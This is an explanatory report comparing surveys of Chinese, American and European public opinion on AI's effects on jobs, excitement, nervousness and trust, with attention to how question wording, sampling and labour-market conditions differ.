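# Chinese and Western public opinion on AI job losses and AI risk

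## The surveys, countries and labour markets being compared

In spring 2025, the polling company Ipsos surveyed people in 30 countries about artificial intelligence (AI), and those in China and Indonesia were the most excited about it. But more than half of Chinese respondents also expect AI to replace their current job, about twice the share of Americans who do. People in North America and Europe tend to report less excitement and more nervousness.

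Most of the evidence for this contrast comes from a handful of surveys, several of them commercial. The surveys differ in their samples, recruitment methods and questions. The respondents also live under different labour laws, welfare systems and governments. Americans, Britons, Germans and the French often give different answers, so "the West" is a loose label.

### The surveys

Ipsos has run its AI Monitor every year since 2022, with a changing list of countries. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly digest from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), published the Chinese figures for 2025, which Ipsos had supplied. The report warns that Ipsos's own published reports may not contain them.

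The largest survey to include China is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. The team gave each respondent a definition of AI, then assigned them one of four subjects at random: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI systems in general. Translators put the questionnaire into each language and back again to check that the questions still matched. The team had run a similar survey in late 2022 in 17 countries, including China, the US, the UK, Germany and France. Comparing the two gives a rough trend, though different people answered each time. KPMG also published the Chinese results in a short country summary, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025).

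Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) is a smaller poll by a public relations firm, covering mainland China, the US, the UK, Germany and Brazil. In China, Edelman did not ask about political leaning or whether people trust government leaders and regulators to tell the truth about AI, so the poll lacks data needed to compare the two political systems.

S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) uses consumer research by the company's Kagan unit among adults who use the internet. The company published the results in June 2026, a year after the fieldwork in China and fifteen months after the fieldwork in the US.

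The fifth survey is academic, and its main part is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random so that researchers can measure the effect of each feature. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed respondents in seven countries two proposals for regulating AI, side by side. Each proposal had three features: its aim (people's safety or technological innovation), its maker (government or technology firms) and its reach (national or international). Respondents picked the one they preferred and rated both on a seven-point scale. They did this nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg registered their hypotheses in advance.

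| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | China | US and larger European countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos AI Monitor, in Stanford HAI | 21 March to 4 April 2025 | 23,216 in 30 countries | Yes | US, UK, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland |
| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to mid-January 2025 | 48,340 in 47 countries | Yes | US, UK, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland |
| S&P Global | US, March 2025; China, June 2025 | 2,500 in the US; 1,000 each in China, South Korea and India | 1,000 | US only |
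| Edelman | 17 to 27 October 2025 | About 1,000 in each of five countries | 1,000 | US, UK, Germany |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | December 2025 | 14,239 in seven countries | 2,036 | US, UK, Germany |

All five sets of Chinese answers come from people who are online. Lundgren and Tallberg, for instance, used the survey company Dynata, which draws its samples from online panels, or pools of people who have signed up to answer internet surveys. Dynata filled quotas for age, gender and education, then weighted the answers to bring each sample closer to the national population. Edelman set quotas by age, gender and region. Online samples can lean towards young, urban and educated people, especially in emerging economies.

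The standard source for Western publics is the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan institute in Washington. Pew recruits its American panel by drawing home addresses at random and inviting the people who live there, so nearly every adult has some chance of selection. For its 2025 survey of 25 countries, Pew interviewed people by telephone in the UK, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and elsewhere in Europe, and face to face in countries such as India, Kenya and Brazil (Pew Research Center, 2025).

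China is not among the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey on AI. It appears only in a question about how far people elsewhere trust China to regulate AI. Pew polled in China for its general surveys of world opinion until the mid-2010s, but there are no Chinese answers to its 2025 AI questions to compare with American ones. Ipsos (2026) also did not include China when it interviewed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google in September and October 2025.

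### Two questions about jobs

Pollsters ask about AI and work in two ways that are easily confused. An own-job expectation is what respondents think AI will do to their current job, and a job-market expectation is what they think it will do to employment nationwide. The two can differ. For example, a plumber may feel safe but expect mass unemployment among office workers, while a bookkeeper may expect software to take over the ledgers but also believe that AI will create plenty of better work.

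Ipsos asked how likely AI was to replace the respondent's current job within five years, and whether AI would make the country's job market better or worse over the same period. Pew's best-known question covers only the job market, over twenty years. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of American adults expected fewer jobs in the country, up from 64% in 2024. Edelman asked employees whether generative AI would soon do their current job entirely, and had all respondents choose between the statements that most people's careers would improve and that they would suffer.

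S&P Global worded its question differently from the other surveys. It asked respondents whether they agreed with the sentence "I am afraid that Artificial Intelligence (AI) could someday eliminate my job." The sentence sets no date and combines a forecast with a feeling, so someone who calmly expects AI to take their job might well disagree. On this question, the Chinese and American answers were almost the same, at 47% and 45%.

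### Work and welfare in China, the United States and Europe

Agriculture employed 22.2% of the Chinese workforce in 2024 and industry 29%, according to official figures cited in *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The article makes a back-of-the-envelope estimate that about 72% of Chinese workers hold jobs that require their physical presence, compared with 47% in the US. It infers that today's AI, which mostly does desk work, threatens a smaller share of jobs in China than in the US in the near term.

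Stephen G. is less reassured in *China on AI Job Loss*, a piece in the same newsletter. He thinks low-wage workers could be the most vulnerable of all, because robots already serve food in restaurants and carry room service in hotels, and robotaxis and delivery drones could undercut China's 200 million gig workers. The two views are compatible if software affects jobs before robots do.

Young people who want office work face the most immediate trouble. Unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds reached 21.3% in mid-2023, nearly double the 2019 rate. China's National Bureau of Statistics then stopped publishing the figure for some months, and when it resumed it excluded students, so the old and new series are not comparable. On the new measure the rate reached a record 18.9% in August 2025, and Stephen G. reports that many people believe the true figure is much higher. The latest figure is lower,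 at about 15%. Chan and Fu (2026), in *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders*, an Associated Press report from August 2026, put overall urban unemployment at around 5% and the youth rate, excluding students, at roughly triple that.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 10.8% of 16- to 24-year-olds in the labour force as unemployed in July 2025. Eurostat's rate for under-25s in the EU was around 15% during 2025, with national rates ranging from about 7% in Germany to about 25% in Spain. The American and European figures include students who are looking for work, so they are only roughly comparable with the Chinese figure. Still, the Chinese rate looks much higher than the American one and fairly typical for the EU.

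The consequences of losing a job differ more. In China, many welfare schemes exclude gig workers, the self-employed and rural residents, and state employees get better benefits than private-sector ones. Employers typically pay 16% of a worker's monthly wage into pension insurance, 6% into medical insurance and 5–12% into a housing fund. Selena Guo, a researcher at the advisory firm China Policy, told ChinaTalk that these contributions discourage hiring and push firms towards outsourcing, interns and AI. China is unlikely to introduce a universal basic income, because Xi Jinping has condemned "welfarism", saying it encourages laziness.

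The safest jobs in China are in the state sector. Some experts estimate that about 50 million people are on a government-funded payroll, and those with a post in the official headcount, known as *bianzhi*, are very hard to dismiss. Some economists expect state-owned firms to hire graduates who can't get jobs at private companies because of AI. Stephen G. doubts that the state sector can absorb many, since local governments are heavily in debt and some already pay their staff late.

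On paper, Chinese employees have more protection against dismissal than American ones. Most Americans work "at will", which means an employer can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason, unless the motive is one the law forbids, such as race, religion or sex. Chinese employers must justify a dismissal. Most European countries also require a valid reason, and German employers must first consult the works council if staff have elected one. British workers are protected against unfair dismissal only after a qualifying period.

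Firms in China get round the statute by using short-term contracts or agency labour, or by waiting for people to leave. Workers also cannot count on a union to enforce their rights. All legal unions, which have some 300 million members in total, belong to a single federation that is part of the Communist Party's apparatus and cannot lead a strike. When workers in Shenzhen tried to organise independently in 2018, the authorities jailed some of those involved.

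The Chinese government is pushing for rapid AI adoption. Under the "AI+" initiative of August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Chan and Fu cite a finding by the market research firm IDC that the share of industrial enterprises using AI models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. China is also ageing fast, and by 2050 it will probably have fewer than two working-age adults for each retiree, against more than 2.5 in the US. Automation could therefore fill some jobs that would otherwise lack workers, but this does little to help people graduating this year.

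### How opinion reaches government

In an electoral democracy, people who dislike what AI is doing to their work can vote against the politicians who allowed it, and candidates know this. American unions can bargain over AI and strike, and workers can sue in courts where a ruling may set a precedent. This pressure can fail, but a government cannot easily stop people from applying it.

China's leaders face no such election, and its courts answer to the Party. Public opinion reaches officials through complaints on social media, investigative journalism, petitions and lawsuits, and officials choose which of these to take up. According to ChinaTalk, a grievance usually spreads first, and then state media stop dismissing it and begin to treat it as a problem of governance. Courts and arbitration panels then publicise a suitable ruling as a "representative case" (典型案例) to guide other courts, arbitrators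 and employers, and regulators write the new position into rules. Recent rulings on workers whose employers replaced them with AI have followed this route. Officials can also restrict it, and in three months of early 2021 the authorities removed more than 11 million cases from the public database of court judgments.

Food-delivery riders provide the clearest example of public anger leading to regulation. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation of the algorithms that set delivery times so short that riders broke traffic rules to meet them. The public reacted angrily, and state media criticised the platforms. In the summer of 2021 the government told the platforms to loosen their time limits and to keep riders' earnings at or above the minimum wage. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whose account of Chinese AI regulation Stephen G. summarises,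 finds that think tanks, scientists, company lobbyists and the bureaucracy do much of the work of designing such rules. Public anger can bring an issue to their attention, but it doesn't give the public a role in drafting the rules.

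## Excitement, nervousness and trust in AI

Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April 2026 for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the newest wave of its AI Monitor. In China, 83% of respondents agreed that products and services using AI make them excited, compared with 33% in the US. Similarly, 85% of Chinese respondents and 38% of Americans agreed that such products have more benefits than drawbacks.

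All these Ipsos statements refer to "products and services using artificial intelligence", so they are mainly about things people buy and use. Someone who loves a translation app can say that AI products excite her and still think AI will be bad for the country. The table shows the share of respondents who agreed with each statement in 2026, unless a figure is marked as 2025.

| Country | AI products make me excited | AI products make me nervous | More benefits than drawbacks |
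|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83% | 40% | 85% |
| US | 33% | 64% | 38% |
| Great Britain | 29% | 62% | 43% (2025) |
| Germany | 45% (2025) | 41% | 49% (2025) |
| France | 40% (2025) | 50% (2025) | 41% (2025) |

Germans and the Chinese have similarly low levels of nervousness about AI, but Germans are far less excited. The British resemble the Americans, and the French fall between the British and the Germans. In its report on the previous year's wave, Ipsos (2025) grouped Britain with the US, Canada, Australia and Ireland as an "Anglosphere" where many more people are nervous than excited. Continental Europe was less nervous and only moderately excited. In Italy and Poland, slightly more people were excited than nervous (49% to 44% in Italy and 49% to 40% in Poland).

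Western countries differ on whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. In 2025 Americans split almost evenly, with 42% agreeing that they do and 41% disagreeing, and the French were nearly as divided. The British leaned towards the benefits by 43% to 33%, although they were almost as nervous as the Americans. In China, 83% agreed and 10% disagreed when Ipsos (2024) asked the same question a year earlier. According to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans call AI's effect on society today mixed, while 35% call it negative and 10% positive.

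Chinese respondents may also have had more specific products in mind. In the 2024 survey, similar shares of Chinese (72%) and American (68%) respondents said they had a good understanding of what AI is. But 81% of Chinese respondents said they knew which products and services use AI, compared with about 40% in each of the four Western countries.

### Why excitement and nervousness are separate scales

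Ipsos measures excitement and nervousness about AI with two separate statements. A respondent can agree with both, one or neither, so a country with more excitement does not necessarily have less nervousness.

In some countries, the shares of respondents who are excited and nervous about AI add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must be both. In Thailand in 2025, 79% were excited and 58% were nervous, so at least 37% were both. By the same reasoning, at least 23% of Chinese respondents in 2026 were both, which is more than half of those who were nervous. In the US, the two figures add up to 97%, so they do not show whether anyone was both.

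Japan is the opposite case, with 46% excited and 29% nervous in 2025. At least a quarter of Japanese respondents agreed with neither statement. Low nervousness can go with enthusiasm, as in China, or with a lack of strong feeling. Germany looks closer to the second, with less than half of respondents excited and less than half nervous.

Pew Research Center instead has people choose whether they are mainly excited about the growing use of AI, mainly concerned, or equally excited and concerned. No more than three in ten adults in any of the 25 countries it surveyed in 2025 said they were mainly excited, and in many countries a larger group chose the last option. Ipsos found 80% excited that same spring in Indonesia, one of the 25 countries.

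Part of that difference comes from who answered. Ipsos surveys people online, whereas Pew Research Center interviewed Indonesians face to face for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). The wording must matter too, because Ipsos counts people who are both excited and worried as excited, and Pew does not. Pew did not survey people in China, so nobody knows how they would have answered its question, but the Indonesian example suggests a figure well below 83%.

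### What people mean when they say they trust AI

Edelman found that 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI in October 2025, compared with 39% in Germany, 36% in the UK and 32% in the US. It asked respondents how much they trusted AI on a nine-point scale and counted the top four points as trust. The question did not specify what AI should be trusted to do, so respondents might have been thinking of a chatbot's accuracy, the companies that make it, or the national effort to develop AI.

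In the three Western countries, trust in AI falls steeply with age. In the UK, 59% of people aged 18 to 34 trust AI, compared with 18% of those aged 55 and over. In the US, the figures are 40% and 23%. In China, the youngest and oldest groups trust AI almost equally, at 88% and 86%. Older Chinese people are more than twice as likely to trust AI as young Americans.

The gap narrows when Edelman asks about enthusiasm. 54% of Chinese respondents "embrace" the growing use of AI and 10% "reject" it, compared with 17% and 49% of Americans. The British and German figures are close to the American ones. These labels are stronger than the answers they cover. Respondents chose between "resistant", "hesitant", "comfortable", "enthusiastic" and "passionate", and Edelman counted the first two as rejecting AI and "comfortable" as neither. Even among people who trust AI, 34% of Germans embrace it, compared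 with 43% of Britons and Americans.

Edelman also found that 85% of Chinese respondents who trust AI agreed that generative AI was being forced on them whether they wanted it or not, compared with between 44% and 48% of Americans, Britons and Germans who trust AI. Chinese respondents may feel that AI is both good and compulsory, which would be reasonable in a country whose government has set targets for its use. They may also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which is known as acquiescence.

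Edelman asked people whether they trusted each of 11 groups, from friends and scientists to chief executives and online influencers, to tell the truth about generative AI. In China, between 80% and 88% trusted each group. In the US, trust ranged from 71% for friends and family down to 27% for chief executives and influencers. The 87% figure for trust in AI in China therefore reflects generally high stated trust as well as opinions of the technology.

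Edelman also asked whether "people like me" were more likely to gain from generative AI or to be left behind. Only 26% of Chinese respondents expected to be left behind, compared with 49% of Germans, 54% of Americans and 58% of Britons. Poorer respondents were more likely to expect this in all four countries. In the poorest quarter of households, the share was 36% in China, 65% in the US and 71% in the UK. Edelman's main Trust Barometer for 2026 seems to have reused these results. An account of it by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives the same averages as the autumn poll, with 54% of low-income and 31% of high-income respondents expecting to be left behind.

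The University of Melbourne and KPMG use a more practical measure of trust in AI at work. According to Stanford HAI, they asked whether employees rely on AI's output when making decisions and whether they are comfortable giving AI tools the information the tools need. On this measure, trust is between 40% and 48% in most North American and European countries. It is much higher in China, where over 80% of employees also say they use AI at work regularly or semi-regularly, compared with about half in most Western countries.

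The American, British and German trust figures in Edelman's poll are all below that range. Edelman asked all adults and the Melbourne team asked employees, but the wording of the questions probably also explains some of the gap. An accountant may rely on AI to check a spreadsheet without trusting "artificial intelligence" in general. The Melbourne team found that people are generally more confident in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security and effect on society.

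Measured use of AI at work also depends on the definition. Edelman counted employees who use AI in their job at least weekly, and found 60% in China and 37% or 38% in each of the three Western countries. The Melbourne figures are higher because "semi-regular" includes people who use AI less than once a week. China is far ahead in both online surveys, but Stanford HAI notes that in figures for whole populations, AI use is higher in richer countries.

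Chinese trust is also lower on more specific questions. In the 2024 Ipsos survey, 66% of Chinese respondents trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, against 43% in Germany, 41% in Britain, 35% in France and 33% in the US.

### How attitudes have changed since 2022

Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about AI* (2022) is based on interviews from November and December 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the next wave, in May and June 2023, the share of people across all surveyed countries who said AI products made them nervous had risen by 13 points to 52%, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). The global average has changed little since then.

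The share of people saying AI products have more benefits than drawbacks also rose between the 2022 and 2025 waves, by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France, nine in China and five in Great Britain. Germany and France started low, at about 37% and 31%. The table covers the four Western countries, and each cell gives the figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025, in that order.

| Country | Excited (%) | Nervous (%) | More benefits than drawbacks (%) |
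|---|---|---|---|
| US | 36, 34, 38 | 63, 64, 64 | 37, 39, 42 |
| Great Britain | 42, 38, 37 | 65, 64, 61 | 46, 46, 43 |
| Germany | 43, 46, 45 | 46, 44, 46 | 42, 47, 49 |
| France | 36, 39, 40 | 52, 49, 50 | 37, 41, 41 |

Optimism about AI fell in both the US and Great Britain in 2026. The share of Americans excited about AI dropped from 38% to 33%, and the share seeing more benefits than drawbacks dropped from 42% to 38%. Both figures had risen in 2025 and are now one point below their 2024 levels.

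The British decline is larger and has lasted longer. Excitement fell from 42% in 2023 to 37% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. Nervousness went from 65% to 62% over the same three years. The British became less excited without becoming more nervous, which a single scale from excited to nervous would not have shown. In Germany, nervousness fell from 46% to 41% in 2026.

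China has fewer readings because it was not in the 2023 wave and Ipsos left it out of its own 2025 report. In the 2022 wave, 78% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, the highest share among 28 countries, according to *AI has more benefits than drawbacks believe 71% urban Indians*, an article on the Indian marketing news site Adgully. The figure was 83% in 2024, about 87% in 2025 and 85% in 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, excitement rose from 80% to 83% and nervousness from 34% to 40%. Two readings are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that Chinese people are becoming more worried about AI without becoming less keen on it.

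Edelman's figures show a growing gap in trust in AI between China and the US. In early 2023, Axios' *Trust in AI is much higher in China than in the U.S* (2023) reported that 72% of people in China and 32% in the US trusted AI. By November 2023 the Chinese figure was 78%, and two years later it was 87%. American trust stayed between 30% and 32% throughout. Over those last two years, trust rose from 33% to 39% in Germany and from 26% to 36% in the UK.

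The British rise contrasts with the falling excitement in the Ipsos data, though most of that fall came after Edelman's poll. Ipsos had already found that the share of Britons who trusted companies using AI with their personal data fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. People may have become more confident in the technology as they used it, but less confident in the companies behind it.

The Melbourne team found that trust in AI had fallen and worry had grown since late 2022 in most of the 17 countries it surveyed twice. Over the same period, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%, with the largest increases in Australia, Canada, the US and the UK. The researchers think that people who used the new tools learned their limits, including their tendency to make things up.

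This finding may be compatible with Edelman's, because the two comparisons start at different times. The Melbourne team ran its first survey just before ChatGPT's release, while the increases in trust that Edelman found in Germany and the UK start a year after the release, when nervousness had already jumped. Trust in those two countries could have dropped sharply in 2023 and then partly recovered.

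## What each public expects AI to do to jobs

In the 2026 Ipsos survey, Chinese respondents were twice as likely as Americans to expect AI to take their own job within five years, but less than half as likely to expect a worse job market over that time.

| Country | AI is likely to replace my current job | AI will make my country's job market worse |
|---|---|---|
| China | 52% | 25% |
| US | 25% | 55% |
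| Great Britain | 22% | 56% |

Even fewer people expect AI to replace their own job in France (18%) and Germany (16%). China's share is at least 27 points higher than that of each of the four Western countries, which are all within nine points of one another.

### Who answered, and what they could answer

Ipsos's figures on what people expect for their own jobs are based on workers' answers. Its New Zealand report, for instance, gives workers' views on this question but the views of New Zealanders in general on the economy. The 52% is therefore a share of Chinese respondents who have a job. It excludes students and unemployed graduates, who are having the most trouble finding office work. The job-market figures cover the whole public, including retired people.

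"Likely" also combines two answers, "very likely" and "somewhat likely". In the 2025 wave, according to Stanford HAI, 11% of workers across all countries said AI was "very likely" to replace their job within five years, about 26% said "somewhat likely" and 56% said "not likely". If Chinese workers divide similarly, most of the 52% answered "somewhat likely".

In China, 25% of respondents expect AI to make the job market worse. The other 75% may not all expect it to improve, because respondents could also say it would stay the same. Still, Stanford HAI singled out China, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore as more hopeful about jobs in 2025. In most of the other countries, half of respondents or fewer expected AI to improve the job market.

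### Expecting to lose a job in a healthy job market

If workers in each country answered the job-market question as the general public did, at least 27% of Chinese workers (52% minus 25%) think AI is likely to take their job but don't think it will make the job market worse. By the same arithmetic, at least 30% of American workers and 34% of British workers expect AI to make the job market worse but don't think it is likely to take their own job.

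Workers can expect AI to take their current jobs and still expect to find new ones. A call-centre worker in Chengdu may expect a chatbot to take over her post and another firm to hire her the next month. Decades of fast growth may have made that seem normal in China. Western workers may expect to keep their jobs even as the job market gets worse, because it can worsen through lower pay and fewer vacancies, which hurt people who are looking for work, while most people who already have jobs keep them.

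King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that six in ten people in the UK think AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates, and that they worry especially about entry-level jobs and young people. Nearly six in ten agree with the 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI might eliminate half of junior office jobs within five years. Half think the economic damage will be worse than in a normal recession. But people are somewhat less concerned about their own jobs.

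Ipsos also asked whether AI would make respondents' own jobs better, worse or neither. According to Stanford HAI, China was among the most hopeful countries here too, so many Chinese workers appear to expect AI both to improve their job and to replace it. Some who expect better jobs may not expect replacement, since 48% did not call it likely in 2026. Some who expect both may take "replace my job" to mean that AI will do their current tasks and leave them with different ones. In China, 78% of respondents also expected AI to help them get things done in less time, against 56% worldwide.

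North Americans and Europeans were less hopeful about both their own job and the job market, but more hopeful about their own job. In the US, 33% said AI would make their job better, compared with 40% on average across all countries. Ipsos found in 2026 that most American workers expect AI to change how they do their job within five years, and that 49% say it has already saved them time. Americans were the most likely of the 32 nationalities to think AI would make their country's economy worse.

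Americans may feel safe partly because they expect AI to spread slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and the public what share of Americans' working hours generative AI would assist by 2030. The experts said 80% and the public said 10%, according to Stanford HAI. People who expect so little use of AI have little reason to fear losing their jobs in the next five years. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 55% of Americans who expect a worse job market were also thinking about the next five years.

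### The rise in China between 2025 and 2026

A year earlier, 43% of Chinese workers had told Ipsos that AI was likely to replace their job. Ipsos interviewed different people each year, so part of the nine-point rise could be chance. If the samples were random, with 500 workers in each year, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about six points. They come from online panels and are not random, but the rise is large enough that it probably reflects a real change. Across all countries surveyed, the share expecting replacement hardly changed between 2024 and 2025.

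Chinese workers had more reasons to worry by 2026. PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (August 2026) reports that technology companies there have cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI, and that fear of losing work has made people reluctant to spend. In a survey by the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business in Beijing, cited in The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026), 91% of respondents worked in industries that had already introduced AI. The survey covered fields such as IT, finance, trade and services, so it offers little evidence about farm or factory workers. Most of the workers The Star interviewed felt some anxiety, and a designer said the only way forward was to keep learning to use AI.

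### Being afraid that AI could someday take a job

In a 2025 S&P Global survey, 47% of Chinese and 45% of American internet users strongly or somewhat agreed that they were afraid AI "could someday eliminate my job". The margin of error is three points for China and 1.9 points for the US, so the difference could easily be chance.

The wording explains much of the contrast with Ipsos. "Could someday" is a much weaker claim than "likely within five years", so if the S&P Global statement were only a forecast, at least as many people in every country should agree with it. But it also mentions fear, which excludes people who expect to lose a job and don't mind.

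In the US, 45% agreed with S&P Global's weaker claim, compared with the 25% who told Ipsos that replacement was likely. The gap suggests that many Americans see AI as a danger to their job in the longer run. In China, 47% agreed with the weaker claim, only four points more than the 43% in Ipsos's spring 2025 survey, the nearest comparison. The most likely reason the gap is so much smaller than in the US is that many Chinese workers who expect AI to replace their job are not afraid of it. Chinese people are twice as likely as Americans to expect AI to take their job in the next five years, but they are not twice as afraid.

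Fear is more common in South Korea and India, where 67% and 68% agreed with the statement in the same research. In India 32% agreed strongly, more than double the share in China, South Korea or the US. S&P Global suggests one reason may be India's large number of jobs in software and call centres.

### Opposite age patterns

Fear of losing a job to AI falls with age in the US, according to S&P Global. It is 55% among 18- to 24-year-olds, 54% among 25- to 34-year-olds, 46% and 44% in the next two age groups, and 35% among people aged 55 and over. In China, the oldest group is more fearful, at 55%.

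Young Chinese people differ from young Americans mostly in how strongly they agree. Only 9% of Chinese 18- to 24-year-olds strongly agreed that they were afraid, compared with 22% of Americans of that age. Among 25- to 34-year-olds, the figures were 13% and 21%. But more than a third of every Chinese age group somewhat agreed, so total agreement in the youngest group is above 42%, which may not be far below the American 55%.

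The figure for older Chinese people is harder to interpret. S&P Global surveyed adults who use the internet, whether or not they had a job. Until China began to raise its retirement ages in 2025, men generally retired at 60 and women at 50 or 55. Many of the older respondents may therefore have had no job, and may have been thinking of past work, a job after retirement or their children's jobs. The oldest American group also includes many retired people, which may have lowered its figure.

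S&P Global found that education and income made little difference to how afraid people were. This is surprising, since many experts expect AI to affect office jobs more than manual ones. Either manual workers are also worried, perhaps about robots, or people judge their own risk differently than experts do.

### Surveys by Chinese institutions

In surveys within China, the share of people who worry about AI and work ranges from about 39% to almost 80%, depending on the question. ChinaTalk describes a 2025 survey, reported in the Communist Party's newspaper *People's Daily*, in which 71.59% of young people were worried about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology". This was their second-biggest concern, after the costs of housing and living. Because the item combines two worries, a graduate who can't find a good job for reasons unrelated to AI could also choose it, so the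 figure doesn't show how many young people fear AI itself.

The research institute of the technology company Tencent surveyed more than 3,000 internet users in September 2025, and nearly 80% were worried that AI would devalue their professional skills. This worry is broader than fear of losing a job, because a translator can keep her job while clients pay her less for each page. Devaluation may be more common than job loss among people whose work AI can partly do, and neither the Ipsos nor the S&P Global question would measure it.

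The Tencent survey also found that younger respondents reported more "occupational anxiety", the reverse of S&P Global's finding for China. The findings may not conflict, because S&P Global asked only about losing "my job". Occupational anxiety can also include worries about finding a first job, pay and promotion, which are common early in a career, so a student with no job to lose may still be very anxious. The two surveys are therefore not a safe basis for saying whether older or younger people in China worry more about AI at work.

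A third survey suggests that concern is falling. In the opinion article *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, Wei (2026), a former correspondent for Chinese state television, cites a survey, released in 2026, of more than 7,000 people. In 2025, 39.44% were concerned about AI displacing workers, down from 60.5% previously. A larger share, 45.79%, named the risk that people who rely too much on AI would lose their own abilities. More than 96% of respondents had heard of AI and over 54% used it.

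This fall may not conflict with the rise that Ipsos found, because the dates differ. The 39.44% is for 2025, when Ipsos found that 43% of Chinese workers expected to be replaced, and the Ipsos figure rose the following year. Concern is also different from expectation, as the S&P Global answers suggest. As people started using AI, some may have come to find it less frightening without thinking it any less able to do their work.

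Wei contrasts the Chinese results with polls of young Americans. In the 2025 Harvard Youth Poll, 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI threatened their job prospects. Gallup found that 48% of Generation Z workers, roughly those born since the late 1990s, thought the risks of AI at work outweighed the benefits, up 11 points from a year earlier. Nearly half of Generation Z respondents to a Harris Poll thought AI had made their degrees irrelevant. These questions differ from the Chinese ones, so the comparison is loose. S&P Global put the same statement to people in both countries, so its research is better evidence for Wei's claim. Young Americans were about twice as likely as young Chinese people to agree strongly.

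### Pew's survey of 37 countries

*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026) finds pessimism about both jobs and economic inequality in Pew's largest survey on AI so far, which covers 37 countries. Pew no longer polls in China, so the survey adds only to the Western side of the comparison.

*More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries are more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income ones. This expectation is most common in Australia and South Korea (76% each), followed by the US (71%), Greece (68%), Canada and Britain (61% each) and France (60%), according to *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a summary by the Russian news agency АПН. Nigeria is the only country where more people expect AI to add jobs (27%) than to cut them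 (26%).

Pew (61%), King's College London (six in ten) and Ipsos (56%) used different samples and questions, but all suggest that most people in Britain expect AI to harm employment. French people are as pessimistic as the British in Pew's survey, though somewhat fewer of them expect to lose their own job. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found more negative views of AI in Australia, Britain, Canada and the US than in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The impact on jobs was one of the things people were most negative about. Pew's French figure suggests that the gap between the two groups of countries is smaller when people are asked only whether there will be fewer jobs.

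Two surveys found opposite majorities in South Korea. In the survey Ipsos ran for Google in autumn 2025, more than 60% of South Koreans expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, according to Stanford HAI. Less than a year later, 76% told Pew that it would lead to fewer jobs. The surveys also differ on Nigeria, where more than 60% expected AI to create more jobs in the Google survey. Americans answered similarly in both, with 67% expecting AI to eliminate jobs in the Google survey and 71% expecting fewer jobs in Pew's. Ipsos is the main source for the finding that Chinese people are hopeful about the job market, so the South Korean discrepancy is a reason to be careful with that finding.

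In every country Pew surveyed, АПН reports, more people thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor than narrow it. In South Korea 54% expected a wider gap, compared with 46% in the US and 42% in Greece. In most countries, no more than a tenth expected a narrower one.

### American expectations in June 2026

Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans whether, over the next 20 years, AI would lead to more jobs in the US, lead to fewer jobs or not make much difference. They could also say they were not sure. Pew switched the order of "more" and "fewer" for some respondents, because people tend to favour certain positions in a list. The question did not ask anyone to agree with a statement, so people's tendency to agree cannot have inflated the result.

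Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024, with increases in every age group. The share expecting little difference fell from 14% to 10%, the share who were not sure fell from 16% to 14%, and the share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%. The new pessimists therefore seem to have come mainly from people who had expected little difference or had been unsure.

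| Age | Expected fewer jobs, 2024 | Expected fewer jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% |

Americans under 30 changed the most, and they are now about as pessimistic about the national job market as those aged 30 to 64. In S&P Global's research, however, they are clearly more afraid for their own jobs than the middle-aged are. They will spend most of the next 20 years at work, and many are still trying to get established.

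Young Americans have also become more worried about AI in general. In 2021, 31% of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2026, 55% were, the first majority Pew has recorded in this age group. Stan (2026), in *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI*, notes that the European Commission has found similar fears among younger workers in Europe. In most of the 37 countries Pew surveyed, young people are also more likely than older people to expect job losses.

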